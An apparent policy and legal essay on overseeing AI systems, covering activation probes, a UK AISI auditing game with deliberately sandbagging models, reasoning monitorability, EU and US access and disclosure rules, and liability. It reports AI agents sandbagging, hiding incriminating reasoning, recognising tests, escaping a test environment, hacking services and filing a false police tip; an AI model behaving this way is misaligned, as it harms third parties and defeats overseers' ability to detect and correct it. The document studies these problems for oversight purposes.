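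In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further and concludes that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Evidence that the activations represent an action as transgressive would support the part of that claim about what is present in the model. It wouldn't show that the model acted because the action was transgressive, and the credential search is a reason not to assume so.

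Anthropic also used features to triage transcripts during training. It flagged those in which a feature such as "strategic manipulation" was unusually strong, had Claude group them and discard the uninteresting groups, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. It never used the features directly as a training signal, which avoids the problem of training against written reasoning.

### UK AISI's auditing game

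These examples come from developers examining their own models, often with a good idea of what they were looking for. UK AISI ran a harder test, using models that might be *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models based on Meta's openly published Llama models. It trained two to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

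The investigators spent 160 hours trying to identify which of five models were sandbagging, without being allowed to train them. They classified one model correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 hours in which they could train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The probes did better than that score suggests. The investigators had trained them on statements the model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. For one sandbagger, whose transcripts looked entirely normal, the probes gave raised scores across many tests. But the probes also gave raised scores in response to double negatives, which the first team had trained an honest model to use. The investigators couldn't tell that the sandbagger's signal was correct, and they didn't trust the probes enough to act on it.

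By UK AISI's count, the study evaluated ten methods, some of them only after the teams knew the answers. The most effective was to train a model on a single correct worked example and see whether its performance jumped. This restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. It also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 percentage points on one test, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

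Regulators can't take error rates from the game, because it involved one team of investigators and only ten models, counting the practice round. Its designers also trained the sandbaggers to escape detection, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that learned to underperform by accident. The game does show that people who have to rely on a method can remain unconvinced by it even when it works on a particular model.

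### Activations as a fallback

The case for relying on activations grows stronger as written reasoning becomes less informative, which AISI found in its December tests, and as greater serial depth lets models do more computation between tokens. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every request. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* calls activation-based methods, which are still immature, a promising backstop. An alternative is to train models to be honest and forthcoming, which many of the experts interviewed thought could become central to oversight with enough effort.

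How well probes can serve as a backstop depends partly on having labelled examples. Developers can collect thousands of requests for malicious code, but nobody has thousands of confirmed cases in which a model secretly worked against its users. Researchers instead use role-play, deliberately corrupted models or another model's judgement. A probe can do well on these substitutes but miss real cases, and there may be too few real cases to test whether it does.

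Further training can also change what the activations mean. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during the later stages of training Mythos Preview. A probe validated on one version of the bank's model might therefore have a different error rate on the next, even if it still ran and produced plausible scores. A provider that relied on the probe would have to revalidate it after each update.

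Experts disagree about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. A probe needs someone to define a property and label examples of it. A natural language autoencoder avoids that step but still has to use human words, so it might describe an unfamiliar concept by the nearest familiar one. The autoencoders for Claude also read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and would miss anything represented only in other layers.

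For hosted models, these measurements depend on the provider. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for popular open models, and UK AISI could run its game because Llama's weights are public. The bank's model is not public, but its provider could test whether the applicant's district influenced the decision on application 5521 if it had kept the weights and the exact input. The applicant, the bank and the regulator would have to trust the provider's result unless they could direct or check the test.

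## What overseers can require without holding the model

The bank's regulator can't check how the model assessed application 5521, because the provider holds the weights, the serving software and most of the records. A regulator in this position has to make demands of the provider. Laws, company policies and research proposals contain five main kinds:

- *Disclosing the design* means describing the model's architecture, its hidden instructions and the software around it.
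- *Reporting measurements* means running tests, for example of how hard a problem the model can solve without writing, and handing over the results.
- *Admitting outside testers* lets people who don't work for the provider run tests of their own.
- *Preserving readable channels* means keeping a model's reasoning, its memory and its messages to other agents in ordinary text.
- *Restricting actions* limits what an agent may do when nobody can read the reasoning behind it.

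| Demand | Explicit steps | Serving layer | Computation in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the design | Shows which tools an agent has and what its log records | Reveals hidden instructions, filters and routing rules, if the provider tells the truth | Shows how long the model can compute without writing, but not what it computes |
| Report measurements | Gives error rates that others can recount from the logs | Shows how often the router picks each model | Estimates what the model can do without text, but says nothing about a single case |
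| Admit outside testers | Lets them replay cases and compare logs | Lets them switch instructions on and off, which settles most disputes about causes | Lets them read and alter activations, as far as the methods work |
| Preserve readable channels | Keeps agents' messages and memories in words | Adds little, because engineers can already read the code | Forces long work into text, while short work stays unwritten |
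| Restrict actions | Stops a harmful call before it happens | Can require approval for changes to the configuration | Limits the harm but leaves the computation unexplained |

In the loan case, disclosure would achieve the most for the least effort. The provider could hand over one text file to show whether its software instructed the model to penalise employment gaps. No such file would show whether the applicant's district affected the decision, so a regulator would need testers to find out.

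### What the EU can order a provider to hand over

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind the bank built its agent on. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the main powers of the Commission's AI Office: demanding documents (Article 91), running its own evaluations (Article 92) and requesting corrective measures (Article 93). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a provider can be fined for failing to answer a request for information, or for answering incompletely or misleadingly. The Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

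According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it obtained don't settle whether the provider is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks to the EU from the most capable models. The Commission's request for access has to give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

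Article 92 refers only to programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

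These powers apply to all three kinds of computation. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let investigators read the router's rules and the hidden instructions. The power to modify the system's state seems to include changing activations, so investigators could swap the internal state for the applicant's district and count the refusals. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging of the evaluation, which keeps the provider from learning what the tests look for.

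The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

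None of this helps the applicant much. One refused loan is not a systemic risk, and the powers belong to the Commission, not to a banking regulator. The Act lets companies that build on another company's model complain to the AI Office, so the bank could do so, but it would have to allege that the provider broke the rules for general-purpose models. Access to the model also can't recover the configuration of 3 March if the provider didn't keep it.

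### What the code of practice says about monitorability

A provider of one of the most capable models can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it meets its duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Martino Lena writes that, in practice, enforcement still happens through the code.

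Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they put a model on the market. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to. The public gets at most a summary. Under Measure 7.5 of the code, signatories provide information about material changes in systemic risk. One example is information that helps judge whether safeguards work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

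In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code turns this request into a duty to file with the AI Office. That duty is weaker than it sounds, because the clause is an example in a list and the code doesn't specify how to measure legibility or which earlier model to compare with.

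Checking legibility would also miss some important changes. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning contains incriminating information less often, but every sentence of it could still be readable. A provider that took the example literally could decide it had nothing to report.

I would expect the AI Office to reject that reading.

The general wording before the example is broader. A monitor that reads reasoning is a safeguard, so anything that makes it miss more misconduct bears on whether that safeguard works. Other parts of the code support this broader reading. Signatories have to describe the model's architecture and how it differs from their earlier models, the limits of each safeguard, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A provider that had added recurrent depth would have to mention it somewhere in such a report. Signatories are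 also asked for the system prompt, but not for the rules a router uses to pick a model.

Martino Lena complains that providers still decide what is relevant and how to describe it. When Astra refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is defensible and errs on the side of overestimating the danger, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. OpenAI also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability.

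She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Providers could choose as they liked at each point, but would have to state and justify their choice. This would make companies easier to compare and challenge. It wouldn't reveal whether a stated reason was the real one, and a company could fill every entry with bland text.

A shared measurement would probably do more for monitorability, because "less legible" means little until everyone measures legibility the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, recommends standard tests whose results developers would publish in their model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that developers can produce such material. It has about 27 pages on monitorability, including separate tests for a model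 that is trying to evade its monitors and one that isn't, and an outside evaluation by UK AISI. But OpenAI chose the tests, so a regulator can't compare the results with another company's.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

American law relies more on disclosure than on access. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess and report catastrophic risks from using the models internally, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Internal use matters because an agent can do harm before its developer has released anything, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

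The article describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who searched three developers' public documents for the people responsible for such tasks. They found no one named as responsible for the risk assessment or for the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. They also found that monitoring of internal coding agents often happens too late to stop anything. OpenAI reviews about 99.9% of this traffic, but roughly 30 minutes afterwards. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. A regulator would learn little about arrangements like these from a quarterly summary that describes the risk as low.

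New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law gives officials the right to test a model's activations.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand a company's internal records. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is well suited to checking a company's public claims against its records. If a provider advertised that it monitored all of its model's reasoning, for example, the agency could look for evidence of that monitoring. But a subpoena for documents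 yields only what somebody wrote down, so it is least useful for computation in a model's activations.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed further disclosure. Its framework would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Why auditors need more than questions and answers

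*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to AI models. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss failures that rare inputs trigger, and has to guess at the causes of failures. White-box access lets the auditor search for such inputs efficiently, examine activations and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues for *outside-the-box* access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

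Later experience supports the paper's main claim but also shows that access alone is not enough to judge a model correctly. In UK AISI's auditing game, investigators with white-box access misjudged most of the models. The most effective method was further training, which an ordinary customer of a hosted model could not have done on the original weights.

Outside-the-box access matters most for the serving layer, because an auditor could not learn from the model's activations who wrote the instruction about employment gaps or when.

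### A structured-access test, step by step

Providers object to white-box audits mainly because they fear losing their weights, which are worth a great deal and which a thief could run without any safeguards. *Structured access* is meant to answer this. Outsiders run agreed tests on a model's internals, but they never receive the weights. For the lending model, it could work like this:

1. The regulator proposes the test. It asks whether the applicant's district affects refusals, and supplies 200 invented applications. It also specifies which internal state to alter, an irrelevant state to alter as a control, and how large a difference would count as an effect.
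2. The provider checks the plan for risks to its weights and to personal data. It can object to a step, but it can't choose the applications. An independent referee settles disagreements.
3. The provider loads the model version and hidden instructions that it used on 3 March. Attestation can confirm that they match the logged ones.
4. The test runs on the provider's machines, or on sealed hardware at the regulator's office. The regulator's experts send in their code and watch it run, without being able to copy files.
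5. A reviewer checks what leaves the room. The refusal counts, the error margins and the experts' notes can leave. The weights and raw activations stay inside, because large numbers of activations could help somebody copy the model.
6. Each side keeps a hash of the plan and the results, so neither can later change what they agreed or found.

The regulator should fix the plan in advance because an expert who tried fifty internal states would probably find one that, by chance, seemed to matter. The provider shouldn't choose the cases, since it could pick those in which the district made no difference. The regulator also needs to keep some test applications secret until the last moment, or the provider could prepare the model for them.

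The EU code contains several provisions for examining a model without holding it. Under Appendix 3, evaluation teams should, where appropriate, get access to the model's activations and reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Providers must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without permission.

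The access terms are narrower after release. Measure 3.5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires providers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't mention activations. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the provider normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days or retaliate against them.

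### What access outside testers have had

In practice, access has depended on the developer's goodwill. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. A year later, METR could not query the main model when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, while UK AISI could rerun Mythos 5 after its own incident.

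Before Astra's release, OpenAI let UK AISI evaluate the model's alignment and monitorability, and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, also evaluated its alignment. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Martino Lena recounts that, only days after the decision on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. She doesn't assume bad faith in either decision, but argues that the public shouldn't have to depend on a company's good intentions for something a regulator could require.

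Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. An embedded team could watch a model change during training and see the serving configuration as engineers edit it. But a team that works beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, so someone outside should still review its findings.

The British government has so far chosen to persuade developers rather than compel them. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements and hopes to work out practices with developers that could later become formal standards. This may keep developers cooperative, but it leaves the institute without a remedy when one declines.

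Testers also have to show they can be trusted with access. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI evaluation, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring of tests and reviewed its test designs before resuming most of its work. A provider could reasonably insist on similar precautions before letting anyone run a model with its safeguards off.

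### Trade secrets

Providers often cite trade secrets in response to demands for disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice considered this defence in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked how the check had produced that rating, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

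The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. A national law can't always give trade secrets priority.

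This fits the declined loan closely. A file of activations would fail the court's test for the same reason a formula would. A replay result showing that the system refused 95 times in 100 with the employment gap, and 10 times in 100 without it, might pass. The applicant could understand that without learning anything about the model's design. But the bank owes the explanation, while the provider holds the instruction that may account for the result. The bank would need a contract that obliges the provider to hand the instruction to an authority.

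The ruling covers decisions about individuals under data-protection law, so it doesn't directly help an official investigating a dangerous model. But the Commission's rules for AI Act proceedings use a similar solution. When a provider faces a possible fine and the file contains another company's secrets, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted documents. They may not pass the documents on, even to the provider that hired them. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers similarly suggest publishing summaries of monitoring data and giving the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

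Secrecy therefore seldom justifies withholding something from everyone, though it can justify limiting who sees it. The case for secrecy is strongest for weights and raw activations, which could help a competitor or thief, and weak for an instruction about employment gaps.

### The *Loss of Oversight* report

What overseers should demand depends on which kinds of evidence will still work in a few years. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.), published by UK AISI in May 2026, examined this through a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and other organisations. UK AISI sorts the evidence into four surfaces: activations, written reasoning, external actions and messages between agents. It concluded that existing methods as a whole largely worked well for the systems of the time. Those methods rely on properties that developers could change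 without meaning to weaken oversight.

The researchers identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, including training that makes reasoning less informative, models that recognise tests, memories stored as numbers and designs that let models reason without text. They rated how likely and how severe each one was for the period before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a probability of 55% to 75%. These ratings are judgements, but the overall conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

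The experts disagreed about several questions that matter for regulation: whether latent reasoning would take over, whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm, and what can be learned about a model's conduct in real use from tests that tempt it to misbehave.

Taylor summarises four main recommendations, which the experts interviewed did not necessarily endorse:

- Developers should use several existing methods together, so that a gap in one doesn't leave them blind. Some past failures could probably have been prevented this way.
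- They should measure the properties that their safety claims depend on, report changes and forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise a safety argument can quietly expire.
- They should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible.
- Researchers should develop replacements, such as training for honesty and better methods for reading activations, in case present methods keep getting weaker.

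The second recommendation is the easiest to turn into law, because a regulator can require a measurement without deciding how anyone should build a model. UK AISI's tests in December strengthened the case for it by showing that some of the properties had weakened within seven months, faster than the team expected. An annual report could therefore be out of date for half the year. The EU code calls for updates at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the case for releasing a model.

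### Should the law require readable reasoning?

A regulator could require developers to keep their models' reasoning in text. OpenAI has made a voluntary version of this commitment, saying it will not accept any further loss of monitorability in its models. That commitment would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides how to measure the loss and what to do if a more capable model is harder to monitor.

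The dispute over Astra has produced technical proposals that a law could use, including Redwood Research's standard for reporting serial depth and Fabien Roger's threshold of 100,000 operations without text. The most prominent licensing bill of the autumn, the Ban Superintelligence Act promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and two members of the House, takes a different approach. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and would have to give its secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

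As Wilkins describes it, the bill limits AI systems by how advanced they are, not by whether people can read their reasoning. But the secretary would have full authority to define "advanced" and could presumably include designs that compute for a long time without producing text.

Critics object that such rules are too broad or too vague. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, since an engineer using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline might already fall under it. He would rather apply existing laws to AI in each industry.

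A ban on latent reasoning would have the same problem, because every language model does some of its computation in activations. Lawmakers would need to set a numerical limit, and, as with Roger's threshold, how much computation it allowed would depend on how the computation was counted.

A fixed limit could also hold back designs that would be safer overall. For example, a law that required text would exclude a new kind of model that did more work without it, even if researchers could reliably read the model's activations. And the limit could favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and tests, over a small one with an unusual design. To reduce this burden, the EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

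These objections are serious, but doing nothing also carries a risk. If a less readable design is cheaper or more capable, a developer that keeps its models readable may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common rule could protect the careful developer. Still, the objections suggest that a limit on depth is a poor first step until there is an agreed way to measure it. Requiring developers to report depth, and how well their models perform without writing, would give regulators the figures they need to set a limit later.

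### Controlling actions and testing outcomes

Overseers could also leave the model's design alone and control what it can do. An external layer, such as a set of rules, a second model or a person, would judge each proposed action and stop the unacceptable ones. UK AISI describes how software can respond to a suspicious output by blocking it, undoing it or having the model produce another. This approach has the advantage of working even if the model's reasoning is unreadable or false.

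Action monitoring works best when an action is plainly harmful in itself, such as deleting a company's backups. The bank's gate would allow an agent to decline an application because the agent is authorised and a credit report is on file. Capable agents may also find harmful sequences of actions in which each step looks innocent, and UK AISI's December tests suggest that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable. Taylor treats action monitoring as a minimum that isn't sufficient on its own.

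A regulator could link an agent's permissions to how well people can monitor it. A bank might let an agent approve loans by itself but require a person to decide on refusals, unless tests had shown that the agent's stated reasons were usually the real ones. The person would have to look at the application before reading the agent's reasons. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that code reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent attaches to its work, and a loan officer could easily do the same.

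Others argue that society can do without explanations if it tests outcomes. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors have long used treatments, such as aspirin, that had been shown to work in trials before anyone understood why. Institutions that test products, track their effects and withdraw bad ones can protect people without knowing how the products work.

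This argument is strong for lending. A regulator could submit invented applications that differ only in the address and compare the refusals. That would give better evidence of discrimination than anything the model wrote about its reasons, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

The argument is much weaker for rare and severe harm. If 1,000 tests reveal no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a year could cause up to 3,000 incidents. Unlike a drug, a frontier model can also increasingly tell whether it is being tested, so the tests may measure how it behaves when it suspects that someone is watching.

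## Who bears the burden when no record exists

Testing can show how a lending system treats applicants in general, but the applicant who wanted €8,000 needs a remedy for one decision. A court will usually ask for proof that somebody was at fault or the system was defective, that the applicant suffered a loss, and that the fault or defect caused it.

A bank may lawfully refuse a loan because of the applicant's debts, but not because of an ethnic background inferred from their district, so the applicant's case depends on the reason. The proof may lie in the provider's configuration for 3 March, which the provider may have deleted, or in activations that nobody can interpret well enough. American and English courts decide most civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the applicant loses if the surviving evidence fits a lawful and an unlawful reason equally well. A missing record therefore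 helps the defendant, even one who failed to keep it.

Other harms are wrong regardless of the reason for them. If an AI assistant deletes a family's photographs while tidying up a home computer, people can see that something went wrong without knowing why it deleted them. Most legal tools that shift the burden of proof work much better in cases like this than in cases like the loan, where the reason determines whether there was a wrong.

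### Disclosure and presumptions under the EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 directive. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

Under Article 9, once the family has presented enough to make its claim plausible, the court can order the assistant's maker to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is reasonable, so handing over billions of activations might not satisfy the order.

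Article 10 tells the court what to presume when proof is missing:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
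| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The family could probably rely on the third, since a log entry showing that the assistant deleted the photographs without being asked would be good evidence of a malfunction.

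Disclosure covers records of explicit steps and of the serving layer, if they exist. For computation in activations, the last presumption matters most because it applies to difficulty of proof caused by technical complexity. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, which requires some evidence from outside the model, such as other users' complaints or a replay.

The directive is weakest when a record once existed but no longer does. A maker that deleted its configuration history has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply. It could then be better off than a careful competitor that kept a damaging log. The time limits make this worse. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, normally within an overall limit of ten years. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months,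 so a claimant could sue on time and find that the maker had lawfully deleted them.

Articles 9 and 10 also leave open whether a maker that still has the weights and the input must replay the computation or only hand over what already exists. This could decide a case that depends on activations, since nobody routinely stores them.

An unreadable design might help a defendant. Article 11 exempts a maker that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A maker could argue that it qualifies because nobody can find a defect in activations. The better reading is that the defect has to be undiscoverable by any means. Ordinary testing can reveal that an assistant deletes photographs, even if no one can explain why it does.

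The directive does make claims involving several companies easier. If the assistant's maker and its model provider are both liable, the family can claim the whole amount from either, and the companies can settle their shares later.

None of this helps the applicant who was refused a loan, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive either, because only natural persons can claim for damage. In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion directive with disclosure rules and presumptions for claims based on fault, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The applicant therefore has to rely on national law and on EU rules about discrimination and personal data.

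### Inferences from lost evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't return them, so nobody could value them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*, which means the court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

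American federal courts now use a narrower rule for electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party had a duty to preserve data for a current or foreseeable lawsuit but lost it because it didn't take reasonable steps, and the data can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to remedy that harm. It can presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep the other side from using the data.

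Suppose the applicant complains in April, and the provider then deletes the instructions it used on 3 March so that a court can't see them. An adverse inference would be appropriate then, but not if the provider had deleted them on a routine schedule before anyone complained, or had never logged which version was running. If the applicant sued only the bank, the bank could also point out that another company had lost the record. Adverse inference therefore covers records of explicit steps and the serving layer, but only if they existed when a dispute was foreseeable. It is little help with activations that nobody recorded, though it could apply if a provider destroyed the weights or inputs needed to recompute them.

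In *Danfoss* (1989), an EU discrimination case, the Court of Justice considered a Danish employer whose staff couldn't tell how it had worked out their individual pay. The court held that if women showed that they earned less than men on average across a relatively large group of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected job applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

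These cases concern employment, but EU law also shifts the burden of proof for ethnic discrimination in services offered to the public. If matched applications showed that the bank's agent refused more people from districts with large ethnic minorities, the bank might have to prove that it had a lawful reason. This rule can apply even when the agent's reasoning existed only in its activations, because applicants can rely on the pattern of results instead. The rule covers only characteristics that the law protects. An employment gap isn't one, although penalising gaps could amount to indirect sex discrimination, since women more often leave work to care for relatives.

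### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes extending it to advanced AI because the technology creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would also be fairer because it would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

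Strict liability works better than any other tool for computation in a model's activations, because the claimant doesn't have to show why the system acted as it did. The claimant still has to show whose system it was, and that takes records of explicit steps. According to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites, OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face until nearly a week afterwards. Without matching records from the two companies, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

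Strict liability also makes little sense for loan refusals. A bank would have to compensate every applicant it turned down, including those who could never have repaid. To avoid this, the law would have to separate wrongful refusals from ordinary ones, which again requires knowing why the bank refused.

Courts can also treat a system's output as the company's own statement. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court rejected the defence that users could check the information themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The wrong was in the published text, so the court didn't need a trace of how the model produced it. By the same reasoning, a bank that sent a false letter couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the model that wrote it.

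### The duty to give reasons

EU data-protection law requires companies to explain certain fully automated decisions, as the court confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Under both laws, a company can't avoid its duty to explain by choosing a complicated system.

This changes what the applicant has to prove. If the bank can't find out why its agent declined application 5521, the applicant can argue that the bank has breached its duty to explain, whatever the reason was. The duty therefore covers all three kinds of computation in principle, but to meet it the bank depends on its provider's cooperation for the serving layer and on replays for activations.

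A breach of the duty doesn't prove that the applicant should have had the loan, so damages may be small. EU law gives people subject to such automated decisions the right to have a person review the case and to contest the outcome, which may be a more useful remedy. A loan officer can make a fresh decision without the old trace. This remedy doesn't help with the deleted photographs, because nobody can make that decision again.

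An organization can also easily appear to meet the duty without doing so. A bank that sends every rejected applicant a letter citing "existing debts" looks compliant until somebody checks whether the explanation is true.

### O'Keefe and Winter on accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They open with that summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which they call a "conspiracy". They also describe OpenAI agents attacking RubyGems, a software service, in May; Google's Gemini breaking out of an outside company's test environment and hacking several businesses; and Anthropic's agents submitting a false tip to a real police department.

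The claim in the essay's title follows if four premises hold:

1. To hold somebody responsible for an agent's conduct, a court has to establish what the agent did and, for many kinds of wrong, what it knew or was trying to achieve.
2. As agents take over work from people, more of the evidence about this will be inside AI systems and less of it in emails and witnesses' memories.
3. When nobody can monitor a system, that evidence is missing, unreadable or unreliable.
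4. The law has no adequate way to assign responsibility without it.

The incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI support the first three premises. Investigators needed the agents' records to work out who had done what, and couldn't fully trust what the agents had written about their reasons. The fourth premise is too strong as stated, since strict liability and the burden-shifting in *Danfoss* both assign responsibility even when no one knows what happened inside a system.

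A gap in liability is much more plausible for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. A Just Security article on generative AI and criminal law points out that criminal liability typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. A model's unpredictability arguably shields its developers, who can say that they neither knew of the harm nor wanted it. The agent itself can't be legally guilty because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons.

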